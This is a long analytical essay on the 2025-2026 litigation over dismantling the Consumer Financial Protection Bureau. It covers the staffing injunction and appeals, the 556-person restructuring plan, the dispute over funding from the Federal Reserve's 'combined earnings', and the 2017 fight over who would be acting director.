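The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* opens with three public statements from February 2025. Musk wrote "CFPB RIP" on the 7th, Vought called the Bureau "woke and weaponized" on the 8th, and Trump said on the 10th that it "was a very important thing to get rid of."

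Internal emails showed officials acting on these remarks. On February 13 an adviser to Vought told personnel staff to send layoff notices by the next day. The Bureau also asked the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, to waive the 60 days' notice that workers normally get in a reduction in force (RIF), the formal name for a mass layoff. The office agreed on February 14, within hours of Jackson's order, which made the waiver useless.

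Employees described the rest of the plan in sworn statements, some under pseudonyms. After the probationary and term staff were dismissed, about 1,200 more people would lose their jobs at once, and most of the others within two or three months. One employee had heard from senior executives that the Bureau would shrink to a room with "five men and a phone in it."

The government relied mainly on Adam Martinez, the Bureau's chief operating officer. The Hill's *Judge blocks Trump administration from dismantling CFPB* quotes him as saying that DOGE arrived "with a very hard fist" and that "the adults were around the table" once Vought's team came in. In this account, a few outsiders caused the chaos in February, and the Bureau had since returned to the work the law required. Paoletta's March 2 message supported this account, but he sent it on the eve of a hearing.

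Jackson did not believe the message reflected a change of intent. She found that the leaders had been trying to close the Bureau when the union asked for an injunction, and that the court had stalled the plan but not ended it. Orrick's *U.S. District Court Blocks CFPB Shutdown; Trump Administration Seeks Immediate Stay* (2025) reports that she called her order an "extraordinary step" and justified it by the risk that the Bureau would be gone before she could rule on whether closing it was legal.

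The injunction of March 28 required the Bureau to preserve its records, reinstate the dismissed employees and withdraw the contract termination notices. It barred the Bureau from enforcing the February 10 stop-work order, sending layoff notices, or dismissing anyone except for individual conduct or performance. Jackson did not tell Vought how many banks to examine or which companies to sue.

### The April layoff notices

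The appeals court loosened the injunction on April 11. It let the Bureau lay off employees after a "particularized assessment" showing that it did not need them for its statutory duties. On April 17 the Bureau notified more than 1,400 people that they would lose access to their computers the next day and their jobs on June 16.

Paoletta and two other Bureau lawyers had made the assessment in less than a week. They concluded that 207 of the Bureau's 1,623 employees could do everything the law required. Supervision would have kept 50 of its 453 people, and the complaint and education division 20 of its 148. The inspector general counts 1,416 intended dismissals. Some other accounts give a figure of about 1,480, which appears to include 67 employees who had already agreed to resign.

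Jackson suspended the notices on April 18, and ten days later the appeals court restored the full ban on layoffs. Officials had therefore prepared a mass layoff in both of the short periods, one in February and one in April, when no court order barred layoffs. That is good evidence for Jackson's finding that the plan had survived her first order. It also means the statute alone did not stop them from preparing layoffs.

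A second case shows how fragile this kind of protection can be. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued 21 agencies for dismissing probationary workers, and in March 2025 a judge in Maryland ordered the Bureau to reinstate those it had dismissed. Another appeals court threw out that order in September, ruling that the states had no right to sue. By then Jackson's injunction had also given the workers their jobs back.

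### Why the August panel ruled for the government

On August 15, 2025, a panel of the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to vacate Jackson's injunction. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees, as the advocacy group People For the American Way stressed in *Trump Judges Approve Trump Firing CFPB Workers and Dismantling Agency*.

The majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Russell T. Vought* (2025) held that these plaintiffs could not use this kind of suit to get a court to stop a president from closing the Bureau. It did not hold that a president may close it. Its reasoning had four steps.

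1. The employees were in the wrong place. A 1978 law, the Civil Service Reform Act, sends federal workers' disputes over lost jobs to specialized bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, and only afterward to an appeals court. The union and the Bureau's employee association were complaining about lost jobs, so Jackson had no power to hear those claims.
2. The remaining plaintiffs had not challenged a particular act. They included the National Consumer Law Center, the NAACP, the Virginia Poverty Law Center and Ted Steege, who had taken over the claim of Eva Steege after her death. They had lost the Bureau's services, not jobs, so the 1978 law didn't stand in their way. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review specific agency actions, such as a rule, an order or a failure to do a definite thing the law requires. No document ordered the Bureau to close. Jackson had inferred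 a "shutdown decision" from emails, firings and contract cancellations, and the majority thought each of those needed its own challenge.
3. The decision was not final in the legal sense. A final action settles someone's rights or obligations. On the majority's view, a decision to close the Bureau did nothing to anyone until officials fired a worker or canceled a service.
4. The Constitution did not fill the gap. The plaintiffs' real complaint was that officials had broken the 2010 law. Under *Dalton v. Specter*, they could not turn that into a constitutional claim just by adding that breaking the law usurps Congress's power.

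The second step follows *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation*, a 1990 Supreme Court case. An environmental group had challenged what it called the government's "land withdrawal review program," which covered well over a thousand decisions about public land. The Court treated the program as a name for all those decisions and told the group to challenge them individually.

By the same logic, a consumer whose complaint the Bureau never forwarded could sue over that complaint. This approach makes sense for an agency that will still exist next year. But if officials are closing the agency, everyone who could forward the complaint might have left by the time the consumer wins an order to forward it.

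Judge Cornelia Pillard, an Obama appointee, made much the same objection in dissent. She accepted Jackson's finding that officials had decided to close the Bureau and thought a court could review that decision even though nobody had published it. In her view, a president may choose how vigorously the Bureau enforces the law but may not decide that the country would be better off without the Bureau.

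The two opinions differ most over what to do with Jackson's findings of fact. Jackson found that the firings and cancellations were steps in carrying out a single decision. In *Lujan*, nobody had made such a decision. If her finding stands, the case looks less like *Lujan* and more like a challenge to an ordinary order that happens to be unwritten. The worry about courts supervising agencies would also be stronger if Jackson had told Vought how to run the Bureau.

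### The rehearing and the pause

The panel had put its ruling on hold so that the union could ask for a rehearing, and the ban on layoffs never lapsed. On December 17, 2025, the court threw out the August decision and agreed to rehear the case en banc (before all its active judges). The order in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Russell T. Vought* (2025) lists eleven judges, seven of them appointed by Democratic presidents. They heard argument on February 24, 2026.

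On March 31, before the judges ruled, Vought approved a smaller layoff. The Bureau asked the court to allow it immediately or send the matter back to Jackson with a 45-day deadline. On June 19 the judges refused to allow the layoff or set the deadline, but told Jackson to consider whether the new plan justified changing her injunction. They kept the appeal and put it on hold. Four judges would have settled the legal questions first, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026).

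Jackson did not decide the question. On July 9, the National Treasury Employees Union and the CFPB told her in their *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay of Proceedings* (2026) that Brian Johnson, the nominee for director, should have a chance to review the plan if the Senate confirmed him. She granted a partial stay the next day. The stay ends 60 days after Johnson's confirmation or on January 3, 2027, whichever comes first, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026). The inspector general gives slightly different dates, but the joint motion also gives 60 days and January 3.

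The injunction remains in force during the pause. When GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* came out on December 1, 2026, the plan was still in litigation.

### The plan to keep 556 people

Geoffrey Gradler, the Bureau's deputy director, set out the smaller layoff in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026), a memo to Vought. The table compares that layoff with the April 2025 notices.

| Division | Posts authorized for 2025 | Staff in March 2026 | Kept under the April 2025 notices | Kept under the March 2026 plan |
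|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and education | 152 | 127 | 20 | 90 |
| Director's office | 73 | 62 | 5 | 15 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 | 50 |
| External affairs | 45 | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| Legal | 87 | 60 | 27 | 60 |
| Operations | 341 | 255 | 30 | 133 |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 22 | 125 |
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 50 | 77 |
| Other | 5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,723 | 1,174 | 207 | 556 |

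Gradler gives a total of 1,723 authorized posts, although his figures for each division add up to 1,708. Reports that the plan would cut two-thirds of the workforce compare the plan's 556 posts with the authorized total, which included many empty posts. Compared with the number of people working there in March 2026, the cut was 618, or 53 percent.

Supervision would lose 273 people and enforcement 87, together well over half of the reduction. The lawyers would stay, and the office that writes regulations would grow from 32 people to 59. The Bureau needs rule writers to repeal rules as well as to make them, so that office can grow even as the agency shrinks.

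The new plan also casts doubt on the old one. In April 2025 Paoletta's team concluded that 20 people could run complaints and financial education. Eleven months later Gradler thought the job needed 90, after consulting the official who had run the complaint system since it began. Gradler says his figure includes some "cushion," and more complaints were coming in by then. Even so, the two figures seem too far apart for both to reflect what the statute required.

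Gradler also cited the budget. In July 2025, Congress had lowered the transfer cap to $466.8 million for fiscal year 2026, and he wrote that it would be "mathematically impossible" to obey the law without a reduction. He compared the cap with the $526.4 million set aside for pay in the 2025 budget, but that budget covered all the authorized posts. At the same average cost, paying the 1,174 people who remained would have taken about $360 million.

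In July the Bureau's chief financial officer, Ngagne Jafnar Gueye, swore in a declaration attached to the joint motion that the Bureau could keep its current staff "indefinitely" under the lower cap, provided its spending grew no faster than labor costs generally. He credited savings and staff departures. The Bureau also still had income from the Federal Reserve, after Jackson ruled in December 2025 that it had to keep requesting the money.

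### Whether 556 people could meet the duties

Gradler went through the statute and assigned people to each duty. The fair lending office, which had 38 positions before Mulvaney's reorganization, would keep four employees. The offices for service members and older Americans and the private student loan staff would have nine employees in total. One person would be the ombudsman, who helps people having trouble with the Bureau, and the director could name a substitute if that person left. Gradler was also the official for private student loan complaints.

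He argued that other divisions would help these small offices, such as by supplying lawyers or drafting their reports. On enforcement and supervision, he relied on the Bureau's discretion. The law requires the Bureau to base supervision on risk, so it need not visit every firm every year. He also argued against Jackson's injunction by quoting her own statement that the public interest in letting an elected president pursue his policies "bears heavily on" how vigorously the Bureau enforces the law.

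The staffing is just about plausible for the number of examinations the Bureau planned. Under the old model, eight examiners spent eight weeks at a firm, or 64 examiner-weeks per examination. At that rate, the 64 examinations on the 2026 schedule would take 4,096 examiner-weeks, while 75 examiners working 45 weeks a year can supply about 3,375. Gradler proposed smaller teams and shorter visits. Halving the team size alone would reduce the work to 2,048 examiner-weeks.

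The 64 planned examinations may not be enough, and the Bureau's figures probably understate the reduction. Gradler counted 107 examinations in 2024, 46 at banks and other depository institutions and 61 at other firms. The Federal Reserve's inspector general counted 107 at depository institutions alone and 93 at other firms, or 200 in all. The planned total is 40 percent lower than Gradler's count and 68 percent lower than the inspector general's. Examinations at the other firms would fall to 22, from 61 by Gradler's count or 93 by the inspector general's.

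The members of Congress who supported the union would say that an agency this small exists mainly on paper. Their argument is strongest for nonbank lenders, because bringing those firms under federal supervision was one of the main reasons for creating the Bureau. Gradler answered that the states already supervise many of these companies. But according to GAO, the Bureau has not defined which states have enough authority or which firms it will leave to them, and it has stopped examining firms jointly with states.

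The critics have a weaker case on complaints. Software sends most complaints straight to the company, and from February 2025 to June 2026 about 24,100 a month needed a person to sort them. Gradler's plan keeps 81 people for complaint work. If they did nothing else, each would sort roughly 300 complaints a month, or 14 each working day. They also have to monitor companies' answers and write reports to Congress, so staffing would be tight, but the work would not be obviously impossible.

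When a statute says an office "shall" exist, a judge can check whether it does. A fair lending office with four people would pass that check unless the judge also asked whether four people could detect discrimination at the country's lenders. Gradler had learned, perhaps from the lawsuit, to assign at least one employee to every duty, which makes his plan much harder to challenge than the April notices.

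### What the Bureau did under the injunction

The injunction kept people on the payroll, but the Bureau's work fell much more than its payroll did. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the Bureau spent $549.6 million from January 2025 through January 2026, 88 percent of it on salaries and benefits.

The stop-work orders interrupted 274 examinations. By January 2026 the Bureau had let staff resume 14 of them, and GAO found that it had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations because they did not match its new priorities. The Bureau also interrupted 189 monitoring reviews, the lighter checks that examiners make between visits, and had resumed none by January. Its travel spending fell from about $500,000 a month to about $2,500, which suggests that examiners were visiting few companies.

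Gradler presented some of this as a cleanup. Supervision had resolved more than 2,000 "matters requiring attention," which are formal instructions to a company to fix a problem. Some dated from 2012, and a company may have fixed the problem years ago while the paperwork stayed open. But in April 2025 the Bureau's leaders had also allowed staff to close such matters because they did not fit the new priorities, so we can't tell from the total how many problems companies fixed.

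Enforcement nearly stopped. The Bureau opened two investigations between February 2025 and January 2026, compared with 15 in the fiscal year that Mulvaney mostly ran. It dropped 18 lawsuits and withdrew from another. GAO's December report found one new enforcement case since the change in priorities, against a historical range of 8 to 56 a year. In five older cases that the Bureau finished, courts ordered one company to pay a $4 million penalty and two others to pay $1 each.

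Gradler pointed out that state attorneys general had continued some of the joint cases the Bureau left and had won results for consumers. But the states' work on those cases doesn't help customers in cases the Bureau had brought alone.

As in Mulvaney's year, payments to consumers hid the decline. The Bureau distributed about $2.06 billion to 4.6 million people in fiscal year 2025, four times as much as the year before, but the money came from penalties and refunds in earlier cases. In the first half of fiscal 2026 it distributed $120.3 million.

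The Bureau also withdrew 70 guidance documents and proposed rules, according to an earlier GAO report cited by PYMNTS. The injunction did not affect this work.

The Bureau's complaint system handled more complaints than ever. The monthly total rose from about 534,700 in January 2025 to 897,000 in June 2026, although officials attribute part of the increase to fraudulent and duplicate filings. In June 2026 about 17,100 complaints were waiting to be sorted by hand, slightly more than the 16,400 that had piled up after the stop-work orders. That month, after seeing a draft of the inspector general's report, the Bureau began to count only complaints older than 30 days as a backlog, which reduced the official figure to about 3,800.

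Meanwhile, the staff shrank without layoffs. GAO counted 679 retirements and resignations from January 2025 to July 2026, almost 40 percent of the workforce and nearly half as many people as the April notices would have removed. The enforcement staff fell from 243 in April 2025 to 137 in March 2026. Jackson's power to forbid Vought from firing employees did not let her stop investigators from leaving an agency that had opened two investigations in a year.

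This fits what Freeman and Jacobs called structural deregulation, except that a court blocked the fastest method and left slower ones open. The injunction still made a large difference, because in July 2026 the Bureau had roughly 1,000 employees instead of 207. A director who wanted to resume examinations could start with those people, though many experienced employees had left.

### What a final ruling would settle

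The full appeals court has to decide whether Jackson had the authority to hear the case and issue the injunction. If the union wins, the ruling will show that a court can stop officials from closing an agency even when they never sign an order to close it. Jackson would then have to decide whether the plan for 556 people continues the shutdown she found in 2025 or is ordinary management by a director who wants a smaller Bureau.

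If the government wins on the panel's reasoning, the injunction will end and the Bureau could carry out the plan, or a harsher one. Employees would take their cases to the civil service bodies, and consumers would have to sue over each missing service separately. The 2010 law would still require the Bureau to exist, but perhaps nobody could enforce that before the staff were gone.

Either side could then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Whoever wins, the ruling would not settle how many examiners the Bureau needs, because Congress never set a number. A union victory also would not revive the dropped lawsuits, which are not part of the case.

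The judges may also never answer the main question. Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels* reported Johnson's comment about staffing at his confirmation hearing. If he takes office and drops the shutdown plan, the government could argue that there is nothing left to stop. The next president who wanted to close an agency without asking Congress would then face the same unsettled law that Vought did in February 2025.

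## Does money from outside the yearly budget protect an agency?

The drafters kept the Bureau out of the yearly budget because they had watched Congress use appropriations to pressure an earlier regulator. Starting in 2011, Republicans in Congress tried for fourteen years to bring the Bureau's money under their control and failed. Mick Mulvaney and Russell Vought did stop the money, each while running the Bureau.

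### What the rule requires

The Federal Reserve must pay whatever the director finds reasonably necessary, up to the transfer cap. PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §5497* adds that the director must take into account any money left from the previous year or quarter. The Board of Governors may not negotiate the amount and can refuse only what exceeds the cap. The U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines* ties that cap to the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, told senators in February 2025 that the Fed had never denied a request because "we don't have authority under the law to do so." A director who needs more than the cap allows can report this to the president and the appropriations committees, and Congress may appropriate more.

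Suppose the Bureau needs $150 million for the next quarter and has $30 million left. The director asks the Federal Reserve for the remaining $120 million, and the Federal Reserve pays it. Congress can't stop the payment without passing a new law, even if a majority dislikes the Bureau. But a director who opposes the Bureau can request no money at all, because the funding rule sets no minimum.

The House's 2009 bill would have narrowed this gap. It would have required the Board to transfer an amount equal to 10 percent of the Federal Reserve System's expenses to the new agency, regardless of how much its director thought necessary. A hostile director could still have left the money unspent, but could not have let the account run out. The Senate's version, which became law, based the amount on what the director judged necessary.

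Mulvaney and Vought each headed the White House budget office while serving as the bureau's acting director, so the director's independence from that office gave the bureau no protection under them.

### Mulvaney's request for zero dollars

On January 17, 2018, Mulvaney wrote to Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that the Bureau needed $0 for the quarter. He expected to spend about $145 million, and the Bureau already had about $177 million, including a reserve that Cordray had kept for emergencies. Mulvaney saw no reason for a large reserve, since the Federal Reserve had never turned down a request from the Bureau.

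Employees still got paid after Mulvaney requested zero dollars, and he asked for money again the next quarter. He also had a decent legal case, because the statute requires the director to count leftover money. A request for zero seems lawful as long as the account can cover the Bureau's duties. But the request used up a reserve that would have kept the Bureau open for a while if a court had blocked the transfers, which by then was a real possibility.

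### The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law." The payday lenders' trade groups that sued over Cordray's lending rule in April 2018 came to argue that the Bureau's funding violated this clause because Congress never voted on the amount. In October 2022 a federal appeals court agreed. If that decision had stood, companies could have challenged almost anything the Bureau had done with the money.

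The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 on May 16, 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association*. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it, and that the 2010 act did both. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented, mainly because they thought the arrangement let the Bureau escape Congress's control over spending.

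After this ruling, a company the Bureau had sued could no longer get the case dismissed by arguing that the way Congress funded the agency was unconstitutional. But the case did not raise the questions of whether a director must draw the money or what "combined earnings" meant.

### Vought stops asking

On February 8, 2025, the day after he took over, Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the quarter from April to June. He gave much the same reason as Mulvaney, that the Bureau could run on its reserves. Mulvaney later asked for more money, but Payments Dive reported in November that Vought had consistently refused it since February. The Bureau spent its reserves while its leaders fought in court over whether they could dismiss most of its staff.

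Those savings had nearly gone by the autumn, so the excuse for asking for nothing was running out too.

### Congress cuts the cap

In the meantime Congress had cut the Bureau's maximum funding by almost half, as the drafters had feared, though not through a yearly spending bill. The budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 lowered the transfer cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this did not qualify for the fast-track procedure they were using to avoid a filibuster. The smaller cut needed only a simple majority, and the law passed the Senate 51 to 50. Repealing the Bureau would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

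The percentage understates the cap in dollars because the law adjusts the cap every year for growth in public-sector pay. The old cap for fiscal year 2025 was about $823 million. Multiplying that by 6.5/12 gives about $446 million. The next yearly adjustment brought the cap for fiscal 2026 to $466.8 million, the figure in Geoffrey Gradler's restructuring memo.

| Yearly amount | Millions of dollars |
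|---|---|
| Cap in fiscal 2013, at 12 percent | 598 |
| Cap in fiscal 2025, at 12 percent | about 823 |
| The fiscal 2025 cap recalculated at 6.5 percent | about 446 |
| Cap in fiscal 2026, at 6.5 percent | 466.8 |
| What the fiscal 2026 cap would have been at 12 percent | about 862 |
| Spending from January 2025 through January 2026, as a yearly rate | about 507 |
| Vought's estimate of what the Bureau needed for fiscal 2026 | 279.6 |
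| Vought's estimate of what it needed under the staffing injunction | 677.5 |

The spending rate comes from the inspector general's total of $549.6 million over thirteen months. That rate was about $40 million above the new cap, but staff departures soon closed the gap.

The lower cap did not constrain Vought much, since he wanted to spend far less than it allowed. It matters more for a future director who wants to rebuild the bureau, because pay alone for every post in the 2025 budget would exceed the cap. That director would have to leave posts empty or ask Congress for help, so the cap will still limit the bureau after the leaders who redirected it have left.

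### How "earnings" came to mean profit

Hal Scott, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, proposed the idea that later threatened all of the Bureau's income. Five days after the Supreme Court upheld the Bureau's funding, Scott argued in the Wall Street Journal that the ruling was of no practical use to the Bureau, because the Bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" and the Federal Reserve was losing money.

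The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it owns and pays interest on banks' deposits. It made a profit every year from shortly after its founding until 2022, when it began raising interest rates to fight inflation and had to pay banks more than it earned on its bonds. In 2024 it paid about $68 billion more in interest than it earned. A central bank can keep operating despite such losses. The Fed records the shortfall as a "deferred asset" and pays this down from later profits before it resumes sending money to the Treasury.

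Several companies that the Bureau had sued adopted Scott's argument in 2024. The Bureau, then under Rohit Chopra, told the courts that "earnings" meant income, and no judge examined the question closely. In 2025 Vought asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. The office answered in *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), dated November 7.

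The Office concluded that combined earnings are the Federal Reserve's revenues minus the interest it pays. Suppose the Federal Reserve takes in $100 billion, pays $110 billion in interest and spends $10 billion on salaries, buildings and other running costs. If earnings means revenue, the Bureau can draw on the $100 billion. On the Office's reading, earnings are minus $10 billion and the Bureau gets nothing. If the interest bill were $95 billion, earnings would be $5 billion and the Bureau could draw its funding, even though running costs would leave the Federal Reserve with a loss.

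The lawyers had a reason for subtracting interest but not running costs. An older law on the Federal Reserve uses "net earnings" for what remains after running costs, and the 2010 act uses "revenues" in other sections. Courts generally presume that Congress means different things by different words, so "earnings" would then mean something between the two. For a bank, the natural candidate is income minus the interest it pays, much as a shop's gross profit is its sales minus what it paid for the goods.

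The lawyers also relied on business usage, in which a company's earnings are its profits, and on the drafting history. The House bill had not named a particular source for the money, but the final law did. Relying on profits would not have seemed risky in 2010, because the Federal Reserve's profit in 2008, during the crisis, was more than 160 times the Bureau's budget for its first full year. The lawyers also argued that by limiting the Bureau to profits, Congress spared the Federal Reserve from having to increase its losses to pay for another agency.

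### Why the profit reading is weak

Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who was already hearing the union's case, rejected the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on December 30, 2025. She noted that ordinary dictionaries first define "earnings" as what someone earns, and that Congress wrote "net earnings" in the older law when it wanted costs subtracted. The second argument is strong against a reading that subtracts every cost, but weaker against the Office's reading, which subtracts only some.

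Her better point is that hardly anyone else uses "earnings" to mean revenue minus interest alone. The government could not show her this usage in a dictionary, an accounting principle or a business practice. The Office had cited the annual reports of four large banks, each with a line for this amount, but it admitted that the labels vary.

Five former Federal Reserve officials supported the union in a brief filed with their *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2025). They objected that the Office had borrowed ideas from private business that don't fit a central bank. The Federal Reserve does not report the figure in question, although someone could calculate it from its accounts. A director deciding how much money to request would therefore have to predict an unpublished number that moves with interest rates.

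Credit Slips' *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025) found a further problem in the backup provision. The government said that a director who could not draw on the Federal Reserve should ask Congress for money. But the law describes such requests as covering needs above the cap, and the Bureau's needs were below it. In a year when the Federal Reserve made no profits, the Bureau might therefore have no clear way to get any money. The Office conceded in a footnote that the provision mentions needs above the cap and does not mention missing earnings. It replied that the list of topics for the director's report was not complete, which is true but leaves the Office with little positive evidence.

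Officials' conduct also suggests that the payments were lawful. The Federal Reserve kept paying the Bureau through more than two years of losses, and Powell testified that it had studied the question "very carefully" before doing so. In July 2025, while the losses were still recent, Congress set a new limit of 6.5 percent on the transfers, and its budget office had assumed that they would continue. Congress would have had little reason to set that limit if the lawful amount was zero.

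Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that her reading creates a needless constitutional problem under the Appropriations Clause. In 2024 the Supreme Court described the Bureau's money as surplus that would otherwise go to the Treasury, and a Federal Reserve running losses has no surplus to send. But every dollar paid to the Bureau reduces what the Treasury will eventually receive, even when the Federal Reserve is running losses. The Office of Legal Counsel made the same point and concluded that the Court's description favored neither side.

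The word could have either meaning on its own, but the rest of the statute and fifteen years of practice make "revenue" much more likely.

### The courts order Vought to ask

The government told Jackson on November 10 that the Bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026. Ten days later, Vought told the president and Congress that he could not legally request money from the Federal Reserve because it "currently has no profits," as quoted by JD Supra. He wrote that the Bureau needed $279.6 million, or $677.5 million if it had to comply with Jackson's injunction. Jackson said the difference was unexplained.

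The injunction had no provision on funding, and the government argued that Jackson could not add one while an appeal was pending. She replied that she didn't need to, because she had already forbidden officials to cause a work stoppage through stop-work orders, forced leave or "any other means," and a lack of money would cause one. She described the supposed lapse in funding as "manufactured by the defendants."

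Vought complied on January 9, 2026, while making clear that he disagreed. He requested $145 million for the first three months of the year, and the Federal Reserve paid it. Four requests of that size would exceed the new yearly cap, but he had taken nothing for the first quarter of the fiscal year, so the remaining three would fit. The Bureau did not appeal Jackson's decision, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).

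Three nonprofit groups had meanwhile filed a separate suit. They use the mortgage data and complaint records that the Bureau must publish, and said they would lose both if it closed. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for them on March 13 in *Rise Economy v. Vought* (2026).

The government argued that the case was over because Vought had now asked for money and the Federal Reserve seemed to be profitable again. The Fed's deferred asset had shrunk from $243.8 billion in early November to $243.7 billion. Davila was not persuaded, because officials still insisted that they would stop asking for money whenever they judged that the profits were gone. The groups might then have to file a new lawsuit every three months.

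Davila also had to resolve a gap in the statute, which requires the director to determine an amount and the Board to transfer it but does not specify who must contact whom. The government argued that Vought had never refused to tell the Federal Reserve what the Bureau needed, because the Federal Reserve had never asked. Davila decided that the duty to make contact falls on the director, who is responsible for ensuring that the Bureau can do its work. He added that the director of one agency has no authority to calculate another's earnings, so Vought could not use the Federal Reserve's losses as a reason not to ask.

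Davila agreed with Jackson that "earnings" means revenue, but for slightly different reasons. He thought the wording of other sections gave little guidance, because each side could cite some that supported its reading. He gave more weight to the purpose of the law. If "earnings" meant profit, the Bureau would probably lose its funding during economic upheavals, when households most need the Bureau.

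Vought had made this decision easier to challenge than the plan to close the Bureau. The appeals judges who ruled for the government in August 2025 had objected that no document ordered a shutdown. This time the Bureau had publicly declared itself bound by a written legal opinion, so Davila had a definite decision to review.

In *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, Berry (2026) reported on September 28 that a third federal judge had since reached the same result, finding the attempt both unlawful and unconstitutional.

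### What the orders leave open

In late 2026 the Bureau still gets its money from the Federal Reserve, under court order and subject to the lower cap. Jackson's order depends on the staffing injunction and would end if the injunction did. Davila's order is independent of the injunction and has no end date, but it only requires the Bureau to request "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary," which is the formula in the statute.

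A director can therefore no longer refuse to request money because the Federal Reserve is losing money, but may still request very little. While the injunction lasts, the Bureau has to pay about a thousand employees, so the request must at least cover their pay. If the injunction ended, a director could request the $279.6 million that Vought named, or less, and claim to have obeyed Davila. The groups would then have to persuade a judge that the sum was too small to carry out the Bureau's duties, and judges are reluctant to write an agency's budget. Mark Paoletta has been responsible for the request since August, and his team concluded in 2025 that 207 people could do everything the law required.

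In June 2026, all eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore and secure the Bureau's funding, according to *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026). Restoring the 12 percent cap would help a director who wanted to rebuild the Bureau. But a director could again request no money unless the law set a minimum or made the transfer automatic, as the House proposed in 2009.

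### Would yearly appropriations be more legitimate?

Vought instead wants Congress to fund the Bureau through yearly appropriations. In July 2026 he told a House committee that the Bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged the committee to restrict the agency's money further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. The principle behind his position is that an agency with power over private firms should regularly have to win the consent of elected representatives, and that a vote in 2010 doesn't count as permanent consent.

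This goes too far as a claim about what makes an agency legitimate. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution doesn't require a yearly vote on funding, and the main federal bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, also fund themselves without one. Congress also kept control of the Bureau's money. In 2025 a Republican majority rewrote the funding provision and cut the limit by nearly half, but chose to keep the money coming from the Federal Reserve.

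Yearly votes do make an agency more answerable. The practical difference arises when Congress can't agree. An agency with standing funding carries on until Congress changes the law. Under yearly appropriations, one house can cut off the money by refusing to pass a bill, and the agency may close even when nobody wants it to. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion in the middle of the longest government shutdown on record. People who think agencies should have to keep justifying themselves will accept the risk of such a closure, but the drafters of the 2010 law would not.

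Yearly appropriations might have given the Bureau some protection from Vought, since Congress would have set the amount and a 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold it. But the foreign aid agency USAID relied on yearly appropriations, and the same administration still shut it down within six months of taking office.

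## Who gets to lead, and would a commission have been safer?

The director decides how far the Bureau's statutory duties and separate funding protect its work. The 2010 law was meant to influence who held that job by limiting a president's power to fire the director and by making the director's own deputy the stand-in when the director was gone. Neither provision kept a president for long from putting his own choice in charge.

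### Two acting directors

Richard Cordray resigned on Friday, November 24, 2017, effective at midnight. At noon that day he appointed his chief of staff, Leandra English, as deputy director, a post that had had no permanent holder since August 2015. At 2:30 p.m. he announced that this would "ensure an orderly succession for this independent agency". At about 8:50 p.m. the White House announced that Mick Mulvaney would take over at 12:01 a.m. These times come from *English v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in the lawsuit that followed.

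English relied on the 2010 law, under which the deputy "shall" serve as acting director "in the absence or unavailability of the Director". President Trump relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act, which covers most posts that need Senate confirmation. Under that act, the top deputy also steps in by default, but the president "may" instead choose another employee of the agency or anyone the Senate has confirmed to a different post. Mulvaney qualified because the Senate had confirmed him as White House budget director.

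Mulvaney had practical control of the Bureau before any judge had ruled. The Bureau's own general counsel had already sided with the president when English sued on Sunday, and that same day the heads of its six divisions agreed to treat Mulvaney as their boss. On Monday he moved into the director's office and staff began following his orders. English kept working, apparently in a different building, and Mulvaney wrote to ask her to stop calling herself acting director and do the deputy's job.

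Her case was respectable. The 2010 law was newer and more specific than the Vacancies Act, and "shall" normally means must. An earlier draft of the 2010 law had said the Vacancies Act would govern a vacancy, but Congress replaced that passage with the deputy clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Who's the Boss at the CFPB?* (2017). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Designating an Acting Director of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2017) that the Vacancies Act also says the top deputy "shall" step in, and that everyone agrees a president can override that.

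Judge Timothy Kelly denied English an emergency order on November 28 and a preliminary injunction on January 10, 2018. He noted that federal laws about officers apply to the Bureau unless a law "expressly" provides otherwise, and that the deputy clause doesn't mention the president. On his reading, the deputy takes over unless the president picks someone else. English also argued that a White House official could not run an independent agency, but Kelly found no such rule in the 2010 law.

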